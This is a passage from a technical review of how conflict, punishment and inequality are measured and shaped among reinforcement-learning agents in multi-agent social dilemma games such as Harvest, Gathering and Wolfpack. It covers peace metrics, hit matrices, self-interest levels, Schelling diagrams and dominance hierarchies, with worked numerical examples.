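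| Agent and partner | Shots | Hits | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 | 3,300 | 30% |
| Cooperative agent with a standard PPO learner | 31,000 | 6,000 | 19% |
| Switching agent with a standard PPO learner | 60,000 | 12,000 | 20% |

From the first row to the last, shots rise 5.5-fold but hits only 3.6-fold. These ratios are rough because the runs varied widely (the standard deviation for the 60,000 shots is 29,000). Shots are the better measure of how often a policy attacks, while hits better indicate how much its targets suffer. Gathering also needs a count of tags, because tagging an agent takes two hits.

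### Peace and lost reward

The usual measure of damage is the peace metric of Perolat and colleagues:

$$P = N - \frac{\text{total time-out steps}}{T}$$

The total is the number of steps spent out of play, summed over all N agents, and T is the length of the episode. If 12 agents play for 1,000 steps and 60 tags each remove an agent for 25 steps, the total is 1,500 and P = 12 − 1.5 = 10.5, so an average of 10.5 agents were in play. Dividing P by N gives the share of time that agents spent in play, here 0.875, which is easier to compare between groups of different sizes.

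Multiplying the number of tags by 25 gives the total time-out steps only if every time-out ends before the episode does. A tag at step 990 of a 1,000-step episode removes its target for only 10 steps, so counting the time-out steps directly is safer.

Demir and colleagues describe peace as the degree to which policies defect, but their formula covers only the removal of agents. Twelve agents that strip every patch bare without firing a shot therefore get the maximum score of 12.

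The measures can give conflicting results even for the same attacks. The next table changes one thing at a time in the example with 12 agents, assuming they fired 200 shots. The fine takes 1 from the attacker and 50 from the target, as in the 2018 games.

| | Shots | Hits | Peace | Reward lost to fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-outs of 25 steps | 200 | 60 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 200 more shots, all misses | 400 | 60 | 10.5 | 0 |
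| Time-outs of 50 steps | 200 | 60 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Fines in place of time-outs | 200 | 60 | 12 | 3,060 |

Peace stays the same if agents fire twice as many shots but the extra ones miss. Longer time-outs lower peace even when agents attack no more often, so a study that varies time-out length can't use peace alone to measure aggression.

Fines don't affect the peace metric, so games that use them need a measure of lost reward instead. Where each apple is worth 1, an agent's loss is the number of apples it ate minus its net return. If hitting another agent deducts 1 and being hit deducts 50, an agent that eats 80 apples, hits others twice and is hit once has a net return of 80 − 2 − 50 = 28, so it has lost 52.

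This subtraction fails if anything besides fines reduces reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of Cleanup in which each cleaning action subtracts 1 from reward, and each penalty hit subtracts 50 and removes the target for 25 steps. Language models wrote the programs that controlled the agents. In the worst run of a first draft, ten agents finished 1,000 steps with a combined return of about −7,900. If they ate nothing, either 7,900 cleaning actions or about 155 penalty hits would explain that total. The two cases would differ in Peace, which would be 10 in the first and about 6.1 in the second. Logging the fines directly would avoid the problem.

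These numbers don't measure whether fighting made the group worse off. Testing that requires a control run with the beam disabled, and the result depends on the game. In Harvest, Perolat and colleagues found that agents without a beam often used up their apples before the end of the episode. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) describes a berry-planting game in which a group does better by settling on one colour of berry. Disabling the beam in that game helped agents settle on a colour.

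### Who hits whom

Group totals don't show which agents attack and which are attacked. A who-hits-whom matrix records this, with one row and one column per agent. The entry in row i and column j is the number of times agent i hit agent j, so each row adds up to the hits an agent gave and each column to the hits it received.

Suppose four agents play for 1,000 steps and land 12 hits, each causing a 25-step time-out. If every agent hits each of the others once, each spends 75 steps out of play. If three agents hit the fourth four times each, the fourth spends 300 steps out of play and the others none. Peace is 3.7 in both cases.

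Even the row and column totals can be misleading. Demir and colleagues trained five agents that earned 1.5 per apple alongside five that earned 0.5. Under one training method, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents targeted them. Two made-up patterns show why these totals can't settle the matter:

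| | Low hits high | Low hits low | High hits high | High hits low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pattern B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

In both patterns, each type gives 20 hits and the high-reward agents receive 30 of the 40, but in pattern B the high-reward agents mostly attack each other. The inference is plausible because the training method gave agents a reason to close income gaps, but only the matrix could confirm it.

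The matrix also needs a baseline. With five agents of each type, a low-reward agent that picked its targets at random would hit a high-reward one five times out of nine. Some agents also get hit more simply because they stand near others. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines a "sanctioning opportunity" as a situation where one agent is close enough to zap another. Dividing hits by opportunities corrects for crowding. If agent A hits B 10 times in 50 opportunities and C 10 times in 500, the rates are 20% and 2%, although the matrix shows 10 for both.

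Pairwise records can also reveal a pecking order. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) builds one by identifying which agent in each pair dominates the other.

### Aggression or punishment?

An agent may fire to get food before a rival does, to keep others out of an area it harvests, or to punish an agent that over-harvests. A hit lowers peace equally in each case, but a designer who wants to reduce fighting might want to keep the punishment.

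Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for zapping in situations where the group tends to zap, and a penalty for zapping in other situations. Groups of these agents collected more reward than ordinary learners in two games. The number of zaps stayed about the same in one game and rose in the other, so the gain must have come from a change in when the agents fired the beam.

To study this change, Vinitsky and colleagues used agents' colours, which in these games reflect what each agent did last. In their berry game, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it has just planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are typically free riders. The researchers compared how likely agents of each colour were to get zapped. Suppose agents zap a grey neighbour at 8% of opportunities and a neighbour that plants the group's main colour at 2%. Free riding is then four times as risky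 as planting the main colour, which gives a learner a reason to plant it.

This pattern looks like punishment, but competition for food could also produce it. A grey agent has usually just eaten, so it may well be standing near other berries that the attacker wants. Vinitsky and colleagues themselves suggest that the first rule the agents follow may be as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Separating the explanations requires more context:

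| Use of the beam | What the hit rate should depend on | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for food | Food within reach of both agents, and how scarce it is | The attacker goes on to eat that food |
| Defence of a territory | Where the target is standing | The attacker stays within a small area |
| Punishment | What the target has just done | Hits continue when the attacker has no food to gain |

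For the second row, Perolat and colleagues measured how much an agent's position varied. When only one of 12 agents could tag, that agent kept to a smaller part of the map than the others and harvested sustainably there.

An analyst can compare hit rates for targets that have and haven't just over-harvested, with the same number of apples nearby. A stronger test would replay the same moment with only the target's colour changed. If the attacker becomes less likely to fire when a grey target turns red, food can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases.

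Any such test needs a definition of wrongdoing. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, no act is wrong in itself, and what counts as a violation depends on which acts the group punishes by zapping. Other studies fix the rule in advance. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) builds taboos on eating certain berries into the environment, so the experimenter knows which agents have broken one. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), competing agents can report each other, and a reported agent can be removed, after which it earns nothing. An "oracle" function checks whether the reported agent broke a rule, so experimenters can count false accusations. They can't identify motives this way, because an agent may report a real violation just to get rid of a competitor.

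A hit can also act as punishment even if that was not its purpose. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the beam to a car horn. A driver may honk only to warn another, who still feels punished and drives differently afterwards. Similarly, a hit made only to get an apple can discourage whatever the target was doing. A study of punishment should therefore test separately whether hits depend on a certain behaviour and whether that behaviour then becomes rarer.

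### How far individual and group interests diverge

Agents' incentives can conflict even if no agent attacks, so measuring that conflict requires looking at payoffs. One simple measure is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium (an outcome where no player can gain by changing only its own choice). In a Prisoner's Dilemma where players get 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator otherwise, the price of anarchy is 6/2 = 3. This ratio measures how much the players lose by defecting, but not how hard it would be to get them to cooperate.

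*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures that difficulty by how much reward the players would have to share. Each player keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperation is still each player's best choice whatever the others do, so a high s* means that a little sharing is enough.

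For the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the calculation has two cases:

- If the other player cooperates, cooperating pays 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 and defecting pays 4s. Cooperating is better if s < 3/4.
- If the other player defects, cooperating pays 4(1 − s), a share of the defector's 4 points, and defecting pays 1. Cooperating is again better if s < 3/4.

So s* = 3/4, and each player has to give away a quarter of its reward. If the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 5, the first condition becomes 5s < 3 and s* falls to 0.6. The price of anarchy stays at 3, so it doesn't reflect the stronger temptation.

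Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the self-interest level. The level does depend on group size, because its minimum is 1/n for n players, at which every player receives the group's average reward. A level of 0.5 is therefore the minimum for two players but well above the minimum of 1/7 for seven.

Sharing equally can be wasteful if a player's choice affects only some of the others. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which defecting earns a player 1 point and cooperating gives 3 points to others. In one game the other two players split the 3 points, and in the other the next player in a circle gets them all. With equal sharing, s* is 3/5 in both games. At that level, each player keeps 3/5 of its own reward and receives 1/5 of each other player's, so cooperating brings back 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 points, the same amount a defector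 keeps of its extra point.

In the circle, however, each player only needs to give reward to the player that helps it. If each passes on a quarter of its reward, cooperating brings back 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, the same amount a defector keeps. Each player can therefore keep 3/4 of its reward. The minimal reward transfer matrix lists how much each player gives to each other player. It shows which pairs need their interests aligned, much as a who-hits-whom matrix shows which pairs fight.

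A Markov game has too many possible policies for this calculation. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates s* by training agents. The agents first train on their own rewards, which often produces selfish policies, and then retrain with smaller and smaller values of s. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the best result.

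With seven agents, the level for Harvest is between 0.29 and 0.33. Total reward averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, where an agent values its own apple two and a half times as much as one eaten by another agent. The range for Cleanup is 0.25 to 0.29, which suggests a slightly stronger clash, but this difference depends on the significance threshold. The Cleanup result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, and the study used a threshold of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, both games would have the same range.

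The estimate also depends on the agents' starting policies. Agents that had first learned alone learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues start from selfish policies because they want to find a level of sharing that can get a group out of a bad outcome.

The method can also show that a game is not a dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split among all five agents. Sharing rewards didn't raise the total, even though the game appears to set self-interest against the common good. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new ones. Cooperating was therefore generally the better choice, even for a selfish agent.

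Willis and colleagues suggest that systems with a low self-interest level (s*) "may be prone to conflict". Their experiments measured total reward, not attacks, so this is still a conjecture. The Prisoner's Dilemma has clashing incentives but no weapon, and agents in Harvest can ruin the apple supply without firing at each other. To test the conjecture, researchers could estimate s* for several versions of a game in which agents can fire a beam, then check whether agents fire more in the versions where s* is low.

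## How conflict arises in training and which features of the environment change it

A low beam-use rate has more than one possible cause. The agents may never have learned to aim, or they may aim well but gain nothing by firing. To find out why a group does or doesn't fight, a researcher can take four steps:

1. Plot all the group metrics over the whole of training.
2. Change one feature of the environment or the learner, and train new agents.
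3. Remove the hostile action and train again.
4. Estimate how much an agent gains by attacking, given what the others do.

The best-known examples of these steps come from the 2017 studies of Gathering and Harvest. Both used deep Q-networks (DQN), neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring. A DQN agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of its recent experience. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units each, so it matters whether newer algorithms give the same results.

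### Plotting the metrics over training

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small Harvest map. It learned a near-optimal policy and harvested apples without exhausting them. So when a group exhausts its apples, it is unlikely to be merely because such agents can't learn a sustainable policy.

They then trained 12 agents together on a larger map, and the group went through three phases. In the first, which they call naivety, agents moved at random and ate whatever apples they came across. The agents gradually got better at finding apples and fired less, so peace rose. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

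The second phase, tragedy, began near episode 900. The agents had become so good at harvesting that they ate apples faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, the map was bare about 500 steps into the episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random.

Maturity, the third phase, began near episode 1,500. Agents learned to tag rivals when apples were very scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose slightly above their levels before the collapse.

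The other two measures recovered as peace fell because a tagged agent can't eat during its time-out. If each of the 12 agents spends a quarter of the episode in time-outs, an average of only nine can eat at any moment. In Harvest, a lower peace score therefore also means less pressure on the apples.

Efficiency was about the same at the start and end of training, so comparing only those two points would have missed the collapse between them. But the curves can't prove that tagging preserved the apples, because agents might have learned to harvest more carefully at the same time.

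### Varying one feature of the environment

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to reappear and how long a tagged agent stays out of play. They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes) and measured how often the agents fired their beams. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and time-outs were long, and less often when apples were plentiful and time-outs were short. The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate did change later in training, it nearly always rose.

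Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict cost". The name could mislead a designer who hopes to deter attacks, because the time-out harms the target and benefits the attacker. To see why, suppose an agent can eat at most one apple every two steps, two agents share the apples equally, and an attack takes ten steps in which the attacker eats nothing.

| New apples per step | Time-out | Apples lost while attacking | Extra apples while the rival is out | Net gain |
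|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 steps | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 5 steps | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 25 steps | 5 | 0 | −5 |

In the first row, each agent eats 0.2 apples per step while both are in play, and an agent on its own eats 0.4. With a shorter time-out, the same attack is no longer worth the time it takes. With one new apple per step, both agents already eat as fast as they can, so the attacker gains nothing by removing its rival.

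In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues varied the reward for a joint capture relative to a lone one. They also varied the capture radius, the distance from the prey within which a wolf shares in the reward. Raising either one increased the average number of wolves per capture. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other to arrive.

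The result for the radius is harder to interpret, because the measure counts the wolves inside the radius. Widening the radius raises the count even if the wolves move as before. Counting wolves within the same distance at every setting would solve this problem, which doesn't affect the result for the team reward.

### Varying the learner

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents while leaving the rules of each game alone:

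| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | Rises | Rises |
| Larger replay buffer (1 million steps of experience instead of 100,000) | Falls | Falls |
| Larger network | Rises | Falls |

The discount factor matters in Gathering because an attack takes time now and brings its benefit later. An apple 25 steps away is worth 78% of an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 7% at 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even agents with the higher discount factor didn't learn to attack, because attacking brought no later benefit.

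Other games can show the opposite effect. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work on the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until every agent cooperated. The timing of the rewards probably explains the difference. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting brings an immediate reward, and any loss comes later, when the partner stops cooperating. It therefore helps to know which behaviour has the delayed reward before predicting the effect of the discount factor. But this doesn't explain the Wolfpack result, because waiting for a partner also brings a delayed reward.

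A larger replay buffer gives an agent more experience of the other agent's policy. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering this helps an agent dodge the beam more than aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chance to learn to coordinate. Alternatively, a larger buffer may slow the shift towards aggression by keeping old experience in use for longer.

Random exploration during training can also affect cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. More exploration made cooperation collapse, most severely when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The agents all shared one network, and the collapse was less severe when they were divided into ten groups with a network each, so the results may not carry over to independent learners.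 They are still a good reason to keep exploration the same when comparing two kinds of agent.

Larger networks lead to more defection in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues found that in Gathering, larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity they tried. They attribute the difference between the games to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an attacker has to track a moving rival and line up the beam, whereas a peaceful agent can mostly ignore the rival and pick apples. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf can ignore its partner, but hunting together requires keeping track of it. A larger network makes it easier to learn behaviour that depends on the other agent.

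Researchers could test this explanation by widening the beam in Gathering. If aiming is the hard part, the gap between small and large networks should shrink.

Better perception does not always lead to more attacks. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated populations that reached more than 60,000 agents and evolved by mutation and selection, without any reward. Agents could kill others and eat the resources they left behind. Agents with vision attacked less often than agents without it, so they would look more peaceful if judged only by their number of attacks, but they were better hunters, and about 75% of their attacks killed.

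A group does not necessarily do better when its members can learn. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied language-model agents that each decide whether to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, letting the agents learn individually by reinforcement made dangerous overloads more likely. The agents had no weapon, so the conflict in this experiment came from competing demands rather than attacks.

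### Removing the weapon

Perolat and colleagues trained the 12 agents in Harvest again without the tagging beam to test whether tagging had preserved the apples. Sustainability ended considerably lower than in the original run because the agents often ran out of apples early.

Tagging therefore helped the group keep its apples, but the comparison doesn't show how. It may have helped by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any moment, by keeping agents out of each other's territories, or by discouraging them from approaching the last apples. A useful control would take agents out of play at random, as often as tagging did in the original run. If the apples lasted equally well, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

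Evidence on group size makes this explanation plausible. Willis and colleagues trained PPO agents in Harvest, starting with one and adding more in stages. Groups of two to four agents avoided depleting the apples in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven ate all the apples early, and none grew back.

Their explanation is that the agent that picks an apple gets all of the benefit, while the group shares the loss of regrowth. If taking one apple now reduces the group's later harvest by 4.5 apples, each agent in a group of four loses 1.125 apples, which is more than the one apple the picker gains. In a group of five, each loses 0.9, so the picker gains more than it loses.

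The experiment doesn't fully isolate group size, though, because Willis and colleagues kept training the same agents as they added new ones. The larger groups therefore also contained more experienced harvesters, and Harvest groups can collapse just because their members get better at harvesting. A fairer comparison would train a group of four for as long as the group of seven.

### Building an empirical payoff matrix

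Removing the beam reveals what tagging does to the group, but not why an individual agent would tag. For that, a researcher needs to know what each choice earns. In a game with two agents, an empirical payoff matrix gives an estimate by treating whole policies as single moves. Leibo and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. Train agents under different conditions and sort their policies into cooperative and defecting ones. For Gathering, the cooperative policies came from settings with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the defecting ones from settings with scarce apples and long time-outs.
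2. Choose policies at random from the two sets and play them against each other for an episode, in every combination of cooperator and defector.
3. Enter each player's return in the matching cell of the matrix.
4. Repeat with new policies until the averages settle.

Suppose two cooperators average R = 60 apples each, two defectors average P = 35 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets S = 20 and the defector T = 75. Greed is T − R = 15 and fear is P − S = 15. Both are positive, and the other conditions for a social dilemma also hold (2R = 120 is greater than T + S = 95), so this setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

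These are estimates, so the differences need error bars. If each average has a standard error of 5 and the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 7. Fear and greed of 15 would then each be about two standard errors above zero, and a few more episodes could change how the game is classified.

Leibo and colleagues repeated the procedure for each setting of the environment. In Gathering, most of the social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three classic types (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt), depending on the setting.

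The matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. A larger network raised defection in Gathering and lowered it in Wolfpack. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a researcher who had only the matrices would have expected the same effect in both. This difference is Leibo and colleagues' main argument for studying the full games.

A peaceful policy trained where apples are plentiful may also do badly where they are scarce because it has never had to search for them. This inexperience would lower S even if the rival never fired, and could be mistaken for an effect of peacefulness. One check is to train some peaceful agents in the scarce setting with the beam disabled and see whether they earn more against the same rivals.

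### Reading a Schelling diagram

With 12 agents, a two-by-two matrix is no longer enough. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the payoff for each of two choices against the number of other agents that make one of them. The table gives made-up average returns for a group of four, where each agent adopts either a policy that tags or one that doesn't:

| Other agents that don't tag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
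|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from tagging | 20 | 26 | 34 | 40 |
| Return from not tagging | 16 | 22 | 26 | 22 |

Tagging gives a higher payoff in every column, so it is the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium is for all four agents to tag and get 20 each. The best outcome for the group is the one with the highest average payoff across all four agents. If three agents don't tag and one does, each of the three has two other non-taggers and gets 26, while the tagger gets 40, for an average of (3 × 26 + 40)/4 = 29.5. The averages for zero to four non-taggers are 20, 23.5, 28, 29.5 and 22, so the group does best with three non-taggers.

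Perolat and colleagues' diagram for agents late in training, after 3,000 episodes, has a similar shape. Tagging is dominant, so in equilibrium all 12 agents tag, but the group collects the most with seven non-taggers and five taggers. The exact number is uncertain, since a reviewer of the paper thought the peak was at six non-taggers. Either way, the group does best with some tagging, which fits the poor result of removing the beam.

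Such a diagram is easy to misread if its horizontal axis counts all the non-taggers in the group instead of only those among the other agents. If the 34 in the example were 24, taggers would still earn more than non-taggers in every mixed group, but tagging would no longer be dominant. A non-tagger in a group with three non-taggers would earn 26, and if it started tagging, it would earn 24 because the group would then have only two.

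Perolat and colleagues describe the non-taggers' curve as a function of the number of other non-taggers, but they also say it meets the group average when all 12 agents are non-taggers, which fits a count of every non-tagger in the group. If the axis shows that total, tagging isn't necessarily dominant even if taggers earn more than non-taggers at every point, because an agent that stops tagging raises the count by one. Testing for dominance requires comparing a tagger's return with a non-tagger's return when there is one more non-tagger.

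Incentives also change as the policies change. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, the same replacement raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. Researchers should therefore make a diagram for each phase of training, especially before and after the metrics change direction.

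The choice of policies also matters. In Guo and colleagues' diagram for open Harvest, a single defector severely reduced the cooperators' returns. The defector typically takes the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators tend to hold back even more when one is present. Defecting here means over-harvesting, so the diagram doesn't measure the incentive to tag.

### Whether the 2017 results hold with newer algorithms

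Later experiments support the collapse in Harvest much more strongly than the recovery:

| Study | Learner | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | DQN | Yes | Yes |
| Caftory and colleagues | DQN | Yes | Yes, in a single run |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Yes | No |
| *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* | Actor-critic | Yes | No |
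| Willis and colleagues | PPO | Yes, with five to seven agents | None reported |

Guo and colleagues also found poor harvests among agents trained on their own rewards with PPO, an actor-critic method that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. These agents collected 67 apples in open Harvest, compared with 420 for agents trained on a shared reward.

Caftory and colleagues tried several PPO settings and longer training, but the agents never recovered. They suggest this is because PPO learns only from what its current policy does. Once every agent harvests greedily, PPO has no other experience to learn from, whereas DQN still has older experience in its buffer. They did not test this explanation by giving PPO a buffer.

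A buffer can't be enough, because DQN agents don't always recover either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten DQN agents in Harvest and averaged the results of ten runs. The average return per agent peaked near 67 and then fell to about 50, and sustainability dropped from about 480 to 260. Wu and Silva report no recovery, although training continued for more than 5,000 episodes and the 2017 recovery began near episode 1,500. One difference is that their agents saw only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw 20 squares ahead. A shorter view might make tagging harder to learn, but nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

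The original evidence for the recovery is also incomplete. A reviewer asked Perolat and colleagues how many runs their training curves averaged, but the published caption doesn't give the number. It is safest to assume that DQN agents can recover under some conditions, and to expect independent learners to over-harvest in Harvest unless a test shows otherwise.

Returns can recover without more conflict. When Wu and Silva added a reward for having a good reputation, the average return rose above 110 and the agents were more peaceful than those without the reward.

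Researchers have followed up the parameter sweeps less than the Harvest experiment. Gallego uses Gathering but fixes both the apples' return time and the time-out at 25 steps, and so doesn't test the effect of either. The evidence that network size has opposite effects in Gathering and Wolfpack still comes only from experiments with the small networks of 2017. Until someone repeats the sweeps with current algorithms, the explanations for the results are a better guide than the sizes of the effects.

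### Changing the environment to reduce conflict

Making apples more plentiful weakens the motive to attack without changing the agents' actions or rewards, but supply may fall again, which makes relying on peaceful agents risky. In the Gathering settings that were Prisoner's Dilemmas, policies learned when apples were plentiful did worse against an aggressive rival than aggressive policies did. Designers should therefore test peaceful agents under scarcity and alongside aggressive agents before relying on them. In Harvest, starting with a full map doesn't prevent a collapse, because later supply depends on how many apples the agents leave unpicked.

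Making attacks less harmful can also reduce them if the attacker gains from the harm. Shortening time-outs reduced attacks in Gathering. In Harvest, however, time-outs reduce harvesting, so shortening them could bring back the tragedy of the commons. Tracking sustainability as closely as the number of attacks would show whether this happens.

Of these changes, only removing the weapon guarantees no attacks, but in Harvest it left the apples less protected. A compromise would be to give the beam to only some agents, such as the five of 12 suggested by the late-training diagram. The designer would have to enforce this division, because agents without the beam would gain by having it. The group would collect more apples but share them less equally, because the taggers would earn more than everyone else.

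A group bonus like the one in Wolfpack works best when cooperation is hard for agents to learn. It can also reward agents that contribute nothing, since a wolf that just stands near the prey gets the same reward as the one that catches it. A very large bonus might make wolves wait for each other so long that they catch less prey. The number of captures should therefore be reported alongside the number of wolves per capture.

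When agents share a resource that can run out, another option is to have fewer agents. But in Willis and colleagues' Harvest experiment, total reward was highest with only one agent. A designer who considered only efficiency and peace would choose a single agent, even though that leaves nothing for anyone else.

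## How inequality arises in training and which features of the environment change it

Agents with the same learning algorithm and reward function can finish training with very different returns. One agent may shut the others out of a good patch, or learn to do so first. Two agents may settle into a habit where the same one always gives way. A group may adopt a convention that suits the skills of most members but not all. A designer can influence these outcomes by changing the environment, for example by moving walls or altering what the agents can observe.

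### Keeping others out of a territory

An agent alone in Harvest has a reason to spare its apples, but in a group, other agents can normally walk into its patch. Perolat and colleagues gave the tagging beam to only one of 12 agents to test whether that agent could make a patch private.

That agent kept to a small area, such as the lower left corner of the map, and generally harvested it sustainably. It defended the area by tagging agents that entered, and it collected more apples than the others. The other 11 agents exhausted the rest, which was most of the map.

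In this experiment, the inequality came from unequal equipment. To see whether inequality would also arise among agents with the same abilities, the researchers gave all 12 agents the beam and trained them on four maps, three of which had walls around four regions.

| Map | Entrances per region | Apples | Inequality | Agent with the early lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | 1 | Same in every region | High | Lost its lead later |
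| Unequal regions | 1 | Denser in one region, where they regrow faster | High | Stayed ahead |
| Several entrances | 3 | As on the first map | Low | Had no lasting advantage |
| No walls | Open | As on the first map | Low | Had no lasting advantage |

The first, third and fourth maps have the same apples in the same places, so the walls explain the difference between them. An agent can guard a single entrance by aiming at one spot, but if there are three, intruders can come in behind it. Adding entrances is therefore a simple way to make returns more equal without changing any agent's reward.

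An agent with more power doesn't always take much more. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a commons game for four agents controlled by language models. Equality was between 0.978 and 1.000 when the agents had the same powers, and fell by an average of 4.1% to 20.5%, depending on the version, when one agent was dominant. In the version with the largest fall, a dominant agent run by GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of the remaining pool, and equality fell by 44.8%. A dominant agent run by o3 took 20.5% of the remaining pool, and equality fell by 4.2%. A study that gives one agent an advantage should therefore report how much that agent actually takes.

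### Testing whether an early lead lasts

On the maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn how to guard a region could collect most of the apples for a long time. To test whether this advantage lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked the agent with the highest reward over the first 1,000 episodes and followed its reward for the rest of training. That agent lost its lead on the even map but kept it on the uneven one.

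An early lead probably fades on the even map because an agent that learns later can take over another region that is just as good. The uneven map has only one best region, and its owner has already had practice defending it. Inequality can remain even when the lead fades, because the early leader may become one of four owners while eight agents are still without a region.

In a test like this, only the later episodes count as evidence, because one of the 12 agents will always have the highest reward in the first 1,000 episodes, even if only by luck. By chance alone, that agent would also come first in the later episodes in about one run out of 12. If this happened in five of 20 runs, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce five or more such runs only about 2% of the time. Perolat and colleagues don't say how many runs their plots are based on, so the plots show that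 both patterns can occur but not how often.

An agent may keep its lead because it is more skilled or because it holds the best region. One way to tell is to copy the leader's network into all 12 agents and compute equality for each new episode. If equality rises, the other agents had been less skilled. If it stays low, holding the best region is enough to create the gap, although a different agent may benefit in each episode.

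This suggests different remedies. Starting every agent from the same trained network ensures that none begins more skilled than the others. If the regions are equally productive, agents gain no advantage by reaching a particular one first.

### Dominance hierarchies

Inequality doesn't require a territory. It can also arise when the same agent gives way every time two agents meet. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues study this with a game called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the game divides six agents into random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. The only thing an agent observes is which opponent it faces. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

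| | Other yields | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Attack** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

A pair of agents has two stable outcomes. In each, one agent attacks and the other yields. Each agent does better in the outcome where it attacks.

The researchers define an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their meetings in which it attacks. Agent A dominates agent B if A's aggressiveness exceeds B's by more than 0.55. For example, A dominates B if A attacks in 95% of their meetings and B in 5%, a difference of 0.90, but neither dominates if the rates are 60% and 30%, a difference of 0.30.

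All 300 trained populations settled into a hierarchy, and 248 distinct hierarchies emerged. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. If an independent coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, only about 2% of hierarchies would have been free of cycles. The outcome for one pair must therefore affect the outcomes for others. Perhaps an agent that learns to attack most of its opponents becomes more likely to attack the rest.

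Which agent ends up on top seems arbitrary. Six agents can form 720 rankings without cycles, and 300 random draws of these rankings would give about 245 different ones, close to the number observed.

The agents enforce the hierarchy without an explicit rule for punishing disobedience. A dominant agent keeps attacking its subordinates because they usually yield, so a subordinate that attacks back usually receives a reward of −10. New agents can learn their ranks in the same way. When the researchers placed two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, a median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with each other matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replacing the top agent, or even most of the group, may therefore not reset the ranks.

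We can work out from the payoffs whether the hierarchy trades equality for less fighting. In a strict ranking, an agent that dominates k of its five opponents averages (5k − 2(5 − k))/5 points per meeting, which is 5 for the top agent and −2 for the bottom one. The table compares this ranking with other ways the six agents could play. It measures inequality by the average gap between two agents' rewards because some rewards are negative.

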